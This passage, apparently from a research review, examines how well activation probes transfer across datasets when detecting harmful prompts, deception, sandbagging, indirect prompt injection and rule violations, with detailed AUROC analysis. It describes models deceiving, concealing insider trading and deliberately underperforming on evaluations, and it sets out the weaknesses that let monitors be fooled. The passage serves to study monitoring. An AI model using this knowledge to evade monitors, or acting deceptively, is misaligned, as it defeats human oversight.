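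They then tested the readouts on new datasets. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, accuracy fell to between 0 and 31%. Since HarmBench contains only malicious prompts, accuracy there is the share that a readout flags, and the worst readout flagged none. On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, accuracy was between 0.4 and 43%. The readouts did better on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, with accuracies of 79 to 95%.

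These figures all use one threshold, so they can't tell us how far the ranking deteriorated. If a readout flags a share $t$ of the malicious prompts and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then

$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t)$$

The lower limit on AUROC counts only the pairs that the readout certainly ranks correctly, those with a flagged malicious prompt and an unflagged harmless one. The upper limit counts every pair except those it certainly ranks wrongly. In the worst case, with Gemma-3-27B, the readout flagged 0% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 10.2% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, which allows any AUROC from 0 to 0.90. At 0.90, moving the threshold would correct most of the errors, but at 0, the readout would rank every malicious prompt below every harmless one. The limits are even wider for Gemini's averaging readout on long prompts, from 0.01 to 0.995.

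There is some evidence that the ranking got worse. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and malicious training set, the readout flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's malicious ones. If every score had fallen by the same amount, a good readout would still flag malicious prompts more often than harmless ones at any threshold. So either the two test sets' scores moved by different amounts, or the readouts relied on something that doesn't separate these sets. An AUROC for each combination would have measured how poor the ranking was.

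Wang and colleagues argue that their readouts respond to superficial patterns rather than to harmfulness. For comparison, they fitted a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, to the same datasets. Its accuracy was 84 to 100%, and usually above 95%. This shows that vocabulary is enough to separate the datasets, so high accuracy on them is unimpressive. However, the comparison covers only familiar data, and it doesn't show what the activation readouts were using.

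The harmless rewrites are stronger evidence. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The readouts had flagged almost all the originals and still flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless versions. They also flagged 40 to 80% of a set of innocent questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that contain alarming words.

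Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rephrase the harmless versions, and the readouts classified 83 to 100% of the rephrased prompts correctly. They take this as confirmation that the readouts had been responding to the phrasing of malicious instructions. It could also mean that the readouts classify any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless, which would fit the results on HarmBench. Rephrasing the harmful prompts in the same way would help distinguish the two explanations.

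When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether these prompts were safe, the answers were correct at least 96% of the time on both the harmless and the malicious datasets. The failure therefore lies in what the readouts learned from their calibration data. The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues suggests one way to improve that data, which is to include harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Their readouts flagged only 5 to 17% of new questions of this kind. The two studies' test sets and thresholds differ too much for a direct comparison, but harmless examples like these penalise a readout for relying on alarming words.

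### Deception across datasets

Deception is harder to detect from vocabulary, because a lie can use the same words as an honest mistake. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) nevertheless reported excellent transfer in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tried two calibration datasets, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other containing responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested for deceptive responses, a property of the model's behaviour, in more realistic situations where the model concealed insider trading or sandbagged (deliberately did badly on an evaluation).

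Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' readout had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 across the evaluation datasets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. They called the approach promising but judged its performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

Results from 2026 on smaller models were very different. Readouts were fitted on one of the role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets, using five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.91 on withheld examples from the same dataset, but the mean AUROC was 0.468 across 30 tests on the other two datasets. The small models were reading responses written by the 70-billion-parameter model, so these tests concern deception in text that a model reads, not the model's own attempts to deceive.

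The mean AUROC of 0.468 is close to chance, but many of the individual readouts were not. All five readouts fitted on role-playing ranked the sandbagging examples mostly in reverse, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. An AUROC of 0.157 means that a random deceptive response outscores a random honest one in only 16% of pairs. Reversing the sign of that readout's scores would raise its AUROC to 0.843, so the scores contain a good deal of information, but only someone with labelled sandbagging examples would know to reverse them. Without the reversal, the readout would direct reviewers mostly to honest answers.

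A readout's ranking can reverse on new data when the readout relies on a feature whose connection with deception changes. Suppose the score is $a + 2b$, where $a$ is +1 for a deceptive response and −1 for an honest one, and $b$ describes the style of the response. If $b$ equals $a$ in the calibration data, deceptive responses score 3 and honest ones −3. If $b$ equals $-a$ in the new data, deceptive responses score −1 and honest ones 1. The ranking reverses even though the readout gives positive weight to $a$, which still indicates deception.

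The datasets could easily contain such a feature. The role-playing examples are free-form dialogues, while the sandbagging examples are answers to multiple-choice questions. Readouts fitted and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs of at least 0.99 on all five models, including one with only a billion parameters. These scores suggest that the sandbagging dataset contains an easy cue, but they don't show what it is.

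### Model size or dataset construction?

One explanation for the gap, which Bajwa and Poesio favour, is that larger models represent deception more clearly. Their best readout for role-playing, fitted on contrasting instructions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had an AUROC of 0.706, which they compare with 0.964 for the 70-billion-parameter model. They tested only one model themselves, but they cite an earlier measurement of the same readout at three model sizes. That measurement was for detecting whether a conversation is high-stakes, which is a property of the input, and the readout scored 0.887 at 8 billion parameters, 0.913 at 27 billion and 0.916 at 70 billion. If size affects deception readouts similarly, it explains only a small part of the gap.

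Their other deception test points towards the data. The same set of readouts reached 0.992 on a dataset called AI Liar, in which the honest and deceptive examples have identical answers and differ only in the situation described beforehand. The calibration pairs work in the same way. In the role-playing data, the situation is the same and the answers differ. The model was the same in both tests, so its size can't explain why one result was so much better. (AI Liar has only 54 examples, but the difference is large.)

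Other tests show that readouts can transfer well in small models and fail in larger ones. *Rift* (2026) fitted readouts for instructed lying on one topic, such as geography, and tested them on another, such as science, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000. However, every dataset used the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the readout may have learned the template's surface structure rather than anything specific to deception.

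*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) varied the kind of deception rather than the topic. Its three datasets contained instructed false answers, role-playing, and statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. Some labels record an instruction to lie rather than an actual lie. Within each dataset, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 for Gemma 3 models of every size. Averaged over the six transfers between datasets, it was 0.53 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.55 for 4 billion, 0.58 for 12 billion and 0.42 for 27 billion. A separate summary in the paper gives higher averages for the two largest models, 0.71 for 12 billion and 0.60 for 27 billion, without explaining the difference. In both sets of figures, the probes transferred less well on the largest model than on the next largest.

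The instructions used in calibration also seem to matter a great deal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception readouts and found that the design of the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, much more than the choice of training data, layer or pooling method. Using the single best readout for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032, while using the best one for each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit because the readouts were chosen after seeing the results, but it suggests that different kinds of deception call for different readouts.

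The results may depend on which layer is read. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) also moved a readout from role-playing to sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the five small models above. They read layer 15 of 32 and obtained an AUROC of 0.606, whereas the test that gave 0.157 read a layer a little over a quarter of the way through the model. The tests may differ in other ways, and layer 15 isn't a neutral choice, because an earlier study had picked it out for its good results across datasets. Still, a reversed ranking at one layer doesn't mean that the whole model represents deception the wrong way round.

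Kumar doubts that the choice of layer explains the transfer results. On the two largest Gemma models, refitting each readout at the layer that worked best within the target dataset slightly lowered the average AUROC. This doesn't contradict the result from layer 15, because the best layer within a dataset may not be the best for transfer between datasets.

Yoo and Skapars also showed that an 8-billion-parameter model's activations contain information that transfers. They described the role-playing activations by their 100 principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and searched for small subsets that worked on a new dataset. Readouts that used about 8 to 15 of these components, with weights still fitted on role-playing alone, reached an AUROC of 0.832 on sandbagging and raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on insider-trading reports. The search needed labels from the new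 datasets, so a monitoring team without them couldn't repeat it. When a language model selected components from descriptions of the role-playing examples alone, AUROC was 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

Dataset construction is a better-supported explanation than model size for the poor transfer on small models. Size may still contribute to the good results at 70 billion parameters, especially since none of the 30 small-model tests used the contrasting instructions that formed one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' calibration sets. Separating the two effects would require testing models of every size with the same calibration data, test data and method of choosing the layer.

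### Injected instructions

Readouts for another property, exposure to indirect prompt injection, have transferred much better. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent (a language model that acts through tools such as email or a web browser) may come across. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, fitted linear readouts to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. The label depends only on the input, so an agent that ignores the instruction gets the same label as one that obeys it.

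One study used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated environments that includes banking, travel and workplace messaging. Each setting combined an environment and its tasks, a set of instructions for the agent, and a type of attack. The study fitted readouts on 8 settings and tested them on 16 in which all three elements were new. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979, compared with averages of 0.46 to 0.59 for random directions. The smallest model scored 0.979 and the largest 0.977, so the results showed no sign that transfer requires a large model.

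These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Dong and colleagues chose each model's layer by its performance on the same 16 settings. Their test on two other agent benchmarks is a useful check, because they had already chosen the layer. The readout for Qwen3-8B reached 0.965 on about 15,000 new decision points without refitting. They also built a Chinese version of AgentDojo. A readout fitted in English scored 0.940 on the Chinese version, and one fitted in Chinese scored 0.953 on the English version, compared with about 0.975 for readouts tested in the language they were fitted in.

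With small calibration samples, the readout did much better on its own training data than on new settings, which suggests that it was learning shortcuts. The gap narrowed as the sample grew. Calibrating on a variety of settings helped less than one might expect. When Dong and colleagues fitted a readout for GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters, on only one of the original eight settings, the readout still reached 0.944 on the new ones.

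A defence built on these readouts provides some evidence on whether a threshold carries over, which AUROC doesn't measure. Whenever the readout's score exceeded 0.5, the defence inserted a short passage about injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning. In unfamiliar environments, the share of successful attacks on Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the passage on every turn protected the agent about as well, but the agent then completed only 54% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69% when the readout triggered the passage. The difference implies that the score stayed at or below 0.5 during much of the ordinary work, although some of those tasks came from familiar environments. The study doesn't report the false positive and false negative rates at that threshold, so we can't tell how precisely it carried over.

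### Errors in recalling an assignment

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) comes closer to the structure of rule-following by studying binding errors, in which a model mixes up which item goes with which. Each prompt contained a list that assigned an action word to each of eight nouns, followed by irrelevant text and a question about one of the nouns. The paper calls the action words obligations, although the model never has to carry one out. The readout detects whether the model's answer is wrong, which, like compliance, depends on how the model's behavior relates to something stated in the prompt.

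Their method compares two answers. A readout predicts the correct action word from the activations at the end of the question, and the score is

$$c = \begin{cases} +\,\text{conf} & \text{if the readout and the model agree} \\ -\,\text{conf} & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

where conf is the readout's confidence in its prediction. A low score means that the model is probably wrong. Averaged over 16 models, this score distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence did. The readout's confidence without the comparison gave almost no improvement (0.003), so the useful information lies in the disagreement.

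A control experiment supports the claim that the readout uses the assignment and not just the words in the prompt. Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question. A readout that just picked a word from the list, or the most recent word, would be right one time in eight. The actual readouts beat that rate on 15 of 16 models, by 37 percentage points on average. Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites, which changed the meaning but kept the form, were a similar test, and their readouts mostly failed it.

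Ravulapalli and colleagues froze the readouts of six models and changed the vocabulary, the style of the irrelevant text, or the amount of interference. Under each change, every model's readout still outperformed the model's own confidence. The average advantage was 0.100, compared with 0.120 for the same models without any change. With two changes at once, it fell to about 0.07, and the readout did worse than the model's confidence on one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, which initially had the smallest advantage.

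These figures are differences between two AUROCs. If the model's own confidence also became less informative after a change, the readout could keep its advantage while getting worse in absolute terms. Predictive entropy, a simpler measure of how uncertain the model is about its answer, may work nearly as well. Before the inputs changed, the score's average advantage over it was only 0.025, with a confidence interval that included zero.

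When a later instruction in the prompt replaced an assignment, the readout was about as accurate on the model's errors as guessing among the listed words. It could recover an original assignment that the model had failed to use, but generally not an amended one. This limit is especially relevant to rules that change.

### What separates the successes from the failures

In the two clearest successes, text in the prompt determines the label, and the readout uses an activation from a fixed position after that text. The text is an injected instruction in a tool result in one case and the correct action word in a list in the other. Whether a statement is deceptive also depends on what the speaker believes, which the text may not reveal. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues' malicious prompts were also explicit and their readouts also used a fixed position.

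The calibration data offer a better explanation of how well readouts carried over to unfamiliar inputs. The positive and negative examples in Dong and colleagues' study came from the same kinds of agent runs, and Ravulapalli and colleagues drew new assignments at random for every question, so only the assignment could indicate the answer. Wang and colleagues took their harmless and malicious prompts from different collections, so any difference in style could also distinguish them. Closely matching the examples is not enough, however. Bajwa and Poesio's calibration pairs differed only in the instruction to be honest or deceptive, but their readouts transferred well only to a dataset whose pairs also had identical answers.

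The evidence is strongest for the effect of pooling. The Gemini study compared pooling methods on the same model and data, so we can be fairly confident that pooling caused most of the failure on long prompts. The evidence that similar formats matter comes from fewer direct comparisons, chiefly Bajwa and Poesio's two test sets, and from a pattern across studies that also differ in their models, layers and definitions of success. The idea that some properties, such as the presence of an injected instruction, are inherently easier to transfer than others has less support. Testing it would require deception and injection datasets with equally well-matched examples and the same range of formats.

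Good transfer can also be misleading if a shortcut happens to work in the new data, as the shared template in *Rift* may have done. Success on one kind of shift is also weak evidence of success on another. For example, the redesigned Gemini readout missed 3% of attacks hidden in very long prompts but 42% of attacks rewritten as stories.

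## Does a compliance readout depend on the rule it is meant to check?

A readout can separate violations from compliant cases without using the rule, because a description of a violation may sound like wrongdoing even when the rule is absent. High accuracy doesn't exclude this. Sadhu and colleagues tested for it in an August 2026 preprint. They define rule blindness as a detector giving the same verdict when the governing rule is removed or replaced. Each of their cases consists of a written rule and a scenario, so they don't test the model's own conduct.

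### How well the readout ranks cases

The audit's main dataset, OmniCompliance, covers 20 domains of regulation and company policy, including European data protection law and Reddit's content rules. The published cases state the outcome, for example that a company paid a fine, which reveals the label. When Sadhu and colleagues removed these statements, the average AUROC fell only from 0.968 to 0.952, so the cases evidently reveal the label in other ways too.

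The readout is a difference of means at the last token. The 0.952 comes from fitting it on all the training pairs in a domain. Fitting it on ten random pairs gives 0.939, and fitting it on two gives 0.888. The distinction is probably simple, since two pairs of examples can capture it this well.

Cruder methods come close to the same result. A bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order, reached 0.896. A direction fitted to separate praise from criticism in film reviews reached 0.914 on the compliance cases. Even random directions averaged 0.714 instead of 0.5, because they too were scored at the best of 17 layers, chosen using labelled cases.

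Before running any experiments, Sadhu and colleagues decided that the readout had to beat the best of several trivial baselines by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 of the 20 domains. It did so in 11. There is some evidence that the activations contain information beyond the surface of the text, though that information may have nothing to do with the rule. After the researchers subtracted the part of the score that vocabulary, sentiment, length and entropy could predict, the remaining score had an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.587 for random directions under the same procedure.

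The test on unfamiliar data used eleven datasets. One direction was fitted on ten of them pooled together, then used to score the one left out. Only the first four datasets in the table concern compliance, and the other seven are labelled for harmful content. TRIDENT consists of professional questions in finance, law and medicine.

| Dataset left out | Readout AUROC | Bag-of-words AUROC |
|---|---|---|
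| OmniCompliance | 0.783 | 0.523 |
| TRIDENT, finance | 0.737 | 0.836 |
| TRIDENT, law | 0.549 | 0.865 |
| TRIDENT, medicine | 0.917 | 0.937 |
| ToxicChat | 0.706 | 0.674 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.708 | 0.725 |
| Aegis 1.0 | 0.639 | 0.685 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.694 | 0.661 |
| WildGuard | 0.718 | 0.623 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| BeaverTails | 0.820 | 0.703 |
| Mean | 0.728 | 0.728 |

The two means are identical, and the bag-of-words model did better on six of the eleven datasets. The readout's large lead on OmniCompliance suggests that it does more than count words, but on the other datasets word counts transferred about as well. The "ten labelled pairs" were ten from each dataset, about 100 in total, and gave the readout a mean of 0.707. Using only ten pairs altogether gave 0.556, the same as random directions.

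As already mentioned, directions scored near chance when a whole family of datasets was withheld from fitting. Those fitted only on compliance data averaged 0.552 on the safety datasets, and those fitted only on safety data averaged 0.476 on the compliance datasets. The safety direction's scores varied widely, from 0.784 on OmniCompliance to 0.314 on TRIDENT's law questions and 0.294 on its finance questions. It ranked most pairs in reverse on both TRIDENT sets.

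Testing directions from one dataset on another shows the same split. Directions from the seven safety datasets averaged 0.74 on OmniCompliance, while directions from the three TRIDENT datasets averaged 0.59. In the reverse test, the OmniCompliance readout averaged 0.64 on the safety data and 0.49 on TRIDENT. So OmniCompliance has more in common with collections of harmful content than with the other compliance data, as we would expect if the readout responds to how bad the conduct sounds.

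Within OmniCompliance, a threshold set to catch 95% of violations in one domain gave an average false positive rate of 27.7% in that domain and 34.7% in the others. At the 95th percentile of domain pairs, the readout flagged 77 to 94% of compliant cases.

### Taking the rule away

To find out whether the rule matters, Sadhu and colleagues altered the rule in every case and refitted the readout from scratch.

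| Text of each case | Readout AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 |
| Scenario without any rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with another rule from the same domain | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from a different domain | 0.955 |
| Rule without the scenario | 0.563 |

Deleting or replacing the rule did not significantly lower the readout's performance in any of the 20 domains. Removing the scenario lowered it significantly in 19, so the test could detect a drop. The bag-of-words model improved from 0.896 to 0.931 without the rule. On four larger Llama and Qwen models, deleting the rule lowered the readout's average AUROC by less than 0.004.

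Because the readout was refitted, this experiment shows only that a readout can do well on OmniCompliance without the rule. Any method would give that result if the scenarios alone determine the labels. The same readout might still use the rule when the rule affects the label.

OmniCompliance isn't unusual in this respect. Of seven public compliance benchmarks in the audit, four were largely solvable by a word-counting model that didn't relate the rule to the conduct. On AIReg-Bench, whose labels come from human experts, word counts reached 0.957 and the readout 0.943. In SafePyramid the shortcut was in the rules, whose text alone predicted the label with an AUROC above 0.90, while the conversation alone gave 0.500. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response meets a formatting instruction, word counts reached only 0.574. The readout reached only 0.628, and in each of seven categories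 it failed to beat a baseline that counts simple features of form.

The tone of the closing words strongly affects the score. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a case reversed 72.4% of the readout's correct alarms but only 3.4% of the bag-of-words model's. A contradictory sentence at the beginning had almost no effect. Moving the rule to the end, after the scenario, lowered AUROC to 0.668. A readout of the last token depends heavily on the text just before it, which here is normally the end of the scenario.

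A sharper test keeps the scenario the same and changes the label by changing the rule. The audit included 208 such pairs, in which one rule permits the conduct and the other prohibits it. The readout calibrated on OmniCompliance scored 0.502, while readouts fitted on the pairs themselves reached 0.887. Because the permissive rule always goes with the label "compliant", a readout can succeed on these pairs by recognising permissive wording and ignoring the scenario. The higher score is therefore not evidence that activations combine rule and scenario.

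### Two rules and two scenarios

The crossed benchmark removes both shortcuts. In one of its templates, a bank may use simplified identity checks only for dormant accounts below a certain balance. The limit depends on whether the account is retail or institutional. In both scenarios, the account holds 2,500 dollars.

| | Retail account (scenario A) | Institutional account (scenario B) |
|---|---|---|
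| Rule 0: limit of 1,000 for retail, 5,000 for institutional | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule 1: limit of 5,000 for retail, 1,000 for institutional | Compliant | Violation |

Sadhu and colleagues built 200 sets of four examples across eight domains. Within a set, each rule and each scenario appears once with each label, so the label cannot be inferred from either one alone. A numerical comparison determines every label, so the labels do not depend on an annotator's judgement.

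Some readouts are bound to fail this test. Suppose a score is the sum of a term that depends on the rule and a term that depends on the scenario:

$$s(R,S) = u(R) + v(S)$$

Add up the scores of the two violations, then those of the two compliant cells:

$$s(R_0,S_A)+s(R_1,S_B) = u(R_0)+u(R_1)+v(S_A)+v(S_B) = s(R_0,S_B)+s(R_1,S_A)$$

If both violations outscored both compliant cells, the first sum would be larger than the last. The two sums are equal, so no choice of $u$ and $v$ allows a threshold to classify all four cells correctly.

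The score does no better than chance on the individual comparisons either. The violation outscores the compliant cell under rule 0 only if $v(S_A) > v(S_B)$, and under rule 1 only if $v(S_B) > v(S_A)$. Without ties, exactly one of these comparisons is right. The same argument applies to the rule term when we hold each scenario fixed, so two of the four comparisons are right and the AUROC within the set is 0.5. Passing the sum through a logistic function doesn't change this, because it preserves the order.

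For a linear readout $d$, the score has this form whenever the activation is a sum of a rule part and a scenario part, $x = f(R) + g(S)$, since $d \cdot x = d \cdot f(R) + d \cdot g(S)$. The readout can pass only if the activation also contains a part that depends on the combination of rule and scenario, which the model has to compute before the readout can detect it. Attention allows a model to do this, so the proof doesn't rule out success.

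A nonlinear readout can itself combine some of the information needed for the verdict. With suitable activations, a small neural network could recover the account type and the limits separately and then compare them. Its success would therefore not prove that the model had computed the verdict.

The benchmark also measures how often a detector classifies all four cells in a set correctly. Independent coin flips would do this for 6.25% of sets on average, and an additive score never does. The guard models in this table are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model prompted for a verdict.

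| Detector | AUROC | All four cells right |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.500 | 0% |
| Readout calibrated on OmniCompliance, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best readout fitted on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, without the rule | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard, with the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Activation whitening | 0.498 | 0% |
| Judge, one-word verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
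| Same judge, step-by-step reasoning | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Most of the detectors got all four cells right less often than coin flips would. This is expected of a detector that gives every cell in a set the same verdict, or that responds to the rule and the scenario separately. The best fitted readout, a small neural network on the activations of Qwen3-8B, detected some of the interaction between rule and scenario. The best fitted readout on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.616, and none on the original 1-billion-parameter model scored above 0.507.

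Putting a rule in a model's input doesn't ensure that the model's verdict depends on what the rule says. Latent Policy Guard, a model with 4 billion parameters, receives a list of policies and names the one that the conduct violates. Sadhu and colleagues gave it 200 violations, each with the broken rule and four irrelevant ones, and it flagged 182. Removing the broken rule changed the verdict to "safe" in 44.5% of those 182 cases, so the rule's presence had some effect. Replacing it with a rule that permits the same conduct changed only 7.1% of the verdicts, about as many as shuffling the list did, although the guard still named the relevant rule's position correctly 91 to 95% of the time.

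### What the crossed test leaves open

The judge's success when it reasons step by step shows that the crossed cases are solvable. Had every method scored at chance, garbled scenarios or faulty labels might have explained it. The control establishes little else. It used one prompt, one random seed and a sample of 40 sets. The reported score of 74.4% (95% interval 58.9 to 85.4%) matches 29 correct sets out of 39, so one set probably went unscored. The reasoning judge also used much more computation than the single-word judge. A larger model might reach the right verdict in one step, and a different judge might fail even with lengthy reasoning.

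The results also don't show whether the failures came from the readouts or the models. Llama-3.1-8B performed at chance when it had to answer immediately, so it may never have compared the balance with the right limit, and a linear readout can't recover a comparison that the model didn't make. Fitting a readout on activations from the end of the judge's written reasoning would help to separate these explanations. If that readout passed, the earlier failures would come from reading the activations too soon. If it failed, the linear method would be a more likely cause.

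Every verdict in the crossed benchmark depends on comparing a number with a limit. That makes the labels certain, but many real rules depend on something else, such as whether a use of data fits the purpose for which a company collected it. The readouts fitted on crossed cases came from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the audit doesn't establish how frontier models would behave. It is also a preprint by one group, which designed both the readout and the benchmark. At 95% detection, the paper reports an in-domain false positive rate for the readout of 16% in one comparison and 28% in another, so its finer differences in error rates deserve little weight. The main result is better supported, because the rule-deletion test and the crossed design have different weaknesses and lead to the same conclusion.

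A defender of readouts could object that many organisations monitor one fixed rule. A readout calibrated only on cases under rule 0 could learn to flag retail accounts and pass institutional ones. It would be correct on every case like those in the table without using the rule's text, but it would get them all wrong once the bank adopted rule 1. A rule-blind readout can therefore support a narrow claim about one version of one rule, provided that the labels in the calibration cases depend on the facts that determine whether the rule is broken. A readout that responds to how bad the conduct sounds can't support even that claim, because a balance of 2,500 dollars sounds equally innocent in either kind of account.

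### Activation whitening on the same test

Rachmil and colleagues reported much more encouraging results for their whitening detector, which measures how far an activation lies from those of compliant conversations. They tested it mainly on DynaBench, a set of dialogues labelled for whether they violate a policy. The detector's best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations caught, was 86.0%. A logistic readout fitted on the same calibration data scored 63.8%, and GPT-4o-mini, given the full policy, scored 70.1%.

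They also describe the detector as robust to long contexts, multi-turn conversations, noisy records of agents' actions, and prompt injection. The calibration examples were mostly single exchanges, while the test dialogues were usually much longer, so the detector did transfer to a different format. But these are all changes in the input, so they don't test whether the verdict changes when the rule changes and the conversation stays the same.

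DynaBench can't easily settle the question either. Sadhu and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model on part of the benchmark's test set, and it reached an AUROC of 0.982 on the rest without using the policy. A detector can therefore score highly on DynaBench without comparing a dialogue with its policy. The whitening detector may not have used the same cues, because it was calibrated on examples written by GPT-4o, and word counts learned from the benchmark's own training set were almost useless on the test set. Latent Policy Guard did better on DynaBench with no policy (0.913) than with either the correct policy (0.681) or an unrelated one (0.687), probably because the policy took up space that the guard needed for the dialogue.

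The crossed benchmark does separate the two abilities, and there the whitening detector scored 0.498 and classified no set completely. The additive proof doesn't explain this failure, because a distance isn't a linear score. If an activation is the sum of a rule part $f$ and a scenario part $g$, its squared distance from the origin is

$$\|f+g\|^2 = \|f\|^2 + \|g\|^2 + 2\,f \cdot g$$

and the last term depends on both parts together. Suppose rule 0 and scenario A each contribute +1 along some direction, and rule 1 and scenario B each contribute −1. The two violations then lie at +2 and −2 and the two compliant cells at 0, so distance from 0 sorts all four correctly.

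Whitening could therefore pass the test, given the right geometry. Sadhu and colleagues kept the detector's existing policy categories and thresholds instead of recalibrating it for the crossed rules. The categories could have affected the AUROC, though the thresholds could not. The result shows that the detector, as released, doesn't generalize to these rules, but not whether compliant examples drawn from the crossed cases would give a better reference point. The detector's robustness to long or noisy dialogues isn't evidence that it is robust to a change of rule.

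### One sign of compliance or many?

If models had the same internal sign for following every rule, a readout of it would transfer to rules it was not calibrated on. OmniCompliance seems at first to support this idea. Sadhu and colleagues found that the 20 directions, one for each domain, nearly coincided in the 1-billion-parameter model. Their participation ratio, the effective number of independent directions, was 1.47, compared with 18.0 for random vectors. A single direction fitted on all the domains did as well as separate ones, with an AUROC of 0.953.

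The rule tests suggest a less interesting explanation, that accounts of wrongdoing in all 20 domains share a tone. Plain instructions such as a word limit allow a cleaner test, because a sentence one word over the limit doesn't sound like misconduct.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that predicts whether its response will follow an instruction. This property is much closer to compliance than harmfulness is, because it relates the model's behaviour to a stated requirement. They distinguished the task, such as writing a letter, from the type of instruction, such as including a given keyword. Readouts from the activation at the first token, before most of the response exists, had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks.

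Heo and colleagues' readout can predict whether a model will include a keyword in a new kind of text, but it performs close to chance on new types of instruction. AUROC on those was only 0.50 to 0.56, and calibrating on as many as 25 types didn't help. Generalizing to new instructions would be more useful for compliance claims than generalizing to new tasks, since rules change and new ones appear.

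In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) tested the idea of a universal sign more broadly, using nine kinds of requirement and three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The requirements included a character count, valid JSON (a data format), a topic, a sentiment and a formal style. They trained readouts to classify whether a response met the requirement, and compared specialist readouts, each fitted on one kind, with a general readout fitted on all nine.

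The general readout was slightly less accurate than the specialists, averaging 0.72 against 0.76 on the Llama model, 0.68 against 0.75 on the Gemma model, and 0.63 against 0.71 on the Qwen model. These averages cover every layer and position, including many where the readouts were close to guessing, so the best readouts did much better. The gap is only weak evidence against a shared sign, since the general readout has to fit nine kinds of data with one boundary.

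Transfer between requirements is more informative, and it was weak and uneven. On the Llama model, for example, a readout fitted on topic reached 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and on avoiding a given word, but readouts fitted on other kinds of requirement were of little use on kinds they were not fitted on.

Rocchetti and Ferrara also used ablation, which means removing part of an activation to see what changes. They repeatedly fitted a linear readout for one requirement and deleted its direction from the activations, stopping when accuracy fell below 0.55. They then applied the same deletions to activations from a different requirement and measured how much that requirement's readout suffered:

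$$\text{normalised drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - 0.5}$$

A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 counts as a drop of 0.5 because the readout lost half of its advantage over guessing. Removing the signal for one requirement damaged the readout for another in only a few pairs, and often in only one direction. If all requirements shared one signal, removing it for any of them would have damaged every readout. Removing the signal used by the general readout also had little effect on most of the readouts for single requirements.

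Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that accuracy was near 0.5 before the response began and rose sharply once it did. They interpret this as evidence that models monitor a requirement while writing and don't plan for it beforehand, but the chance accuracy before the response is a consequence of their design. The responses came from a fixed collection, written by four language models or taken from existing texts, and the researchers ran them through the model afterwards. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so if a prompt is followed by a correct response in one example and an incorrect one in another, the activations before the response are identical and no readout could predict which was coming. This result doesn't conflict with the early predictions of Heo and colleagues, whose readouts dealt with responses that the model itself went on to produce.

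The two studies largely agree on how well readouts transfer. Both found signals that work for a familiar requirement but lose most of their usefulness for an unrelated one. The studies differ mainly in what they call this, and neither study's results support using one readout for every rule.

Research on deception supports the same conclusion, although lying is a different property from breaking a rule. As described earlier, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that matching the readout to the kind of deception worked better than using the best single readout for every kind. The matched readouts came from 23 pairs of instructions, most of them written for a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Their gains over generic instructions varied widely. For lies that the model told under pressure about facts it knew, the generic readout scored 0.374, worse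 than chance, while one calibrated with instructions about pressure scored 0.697. For a game in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, the generic readout already scored 0.984, and matching added 0.001.

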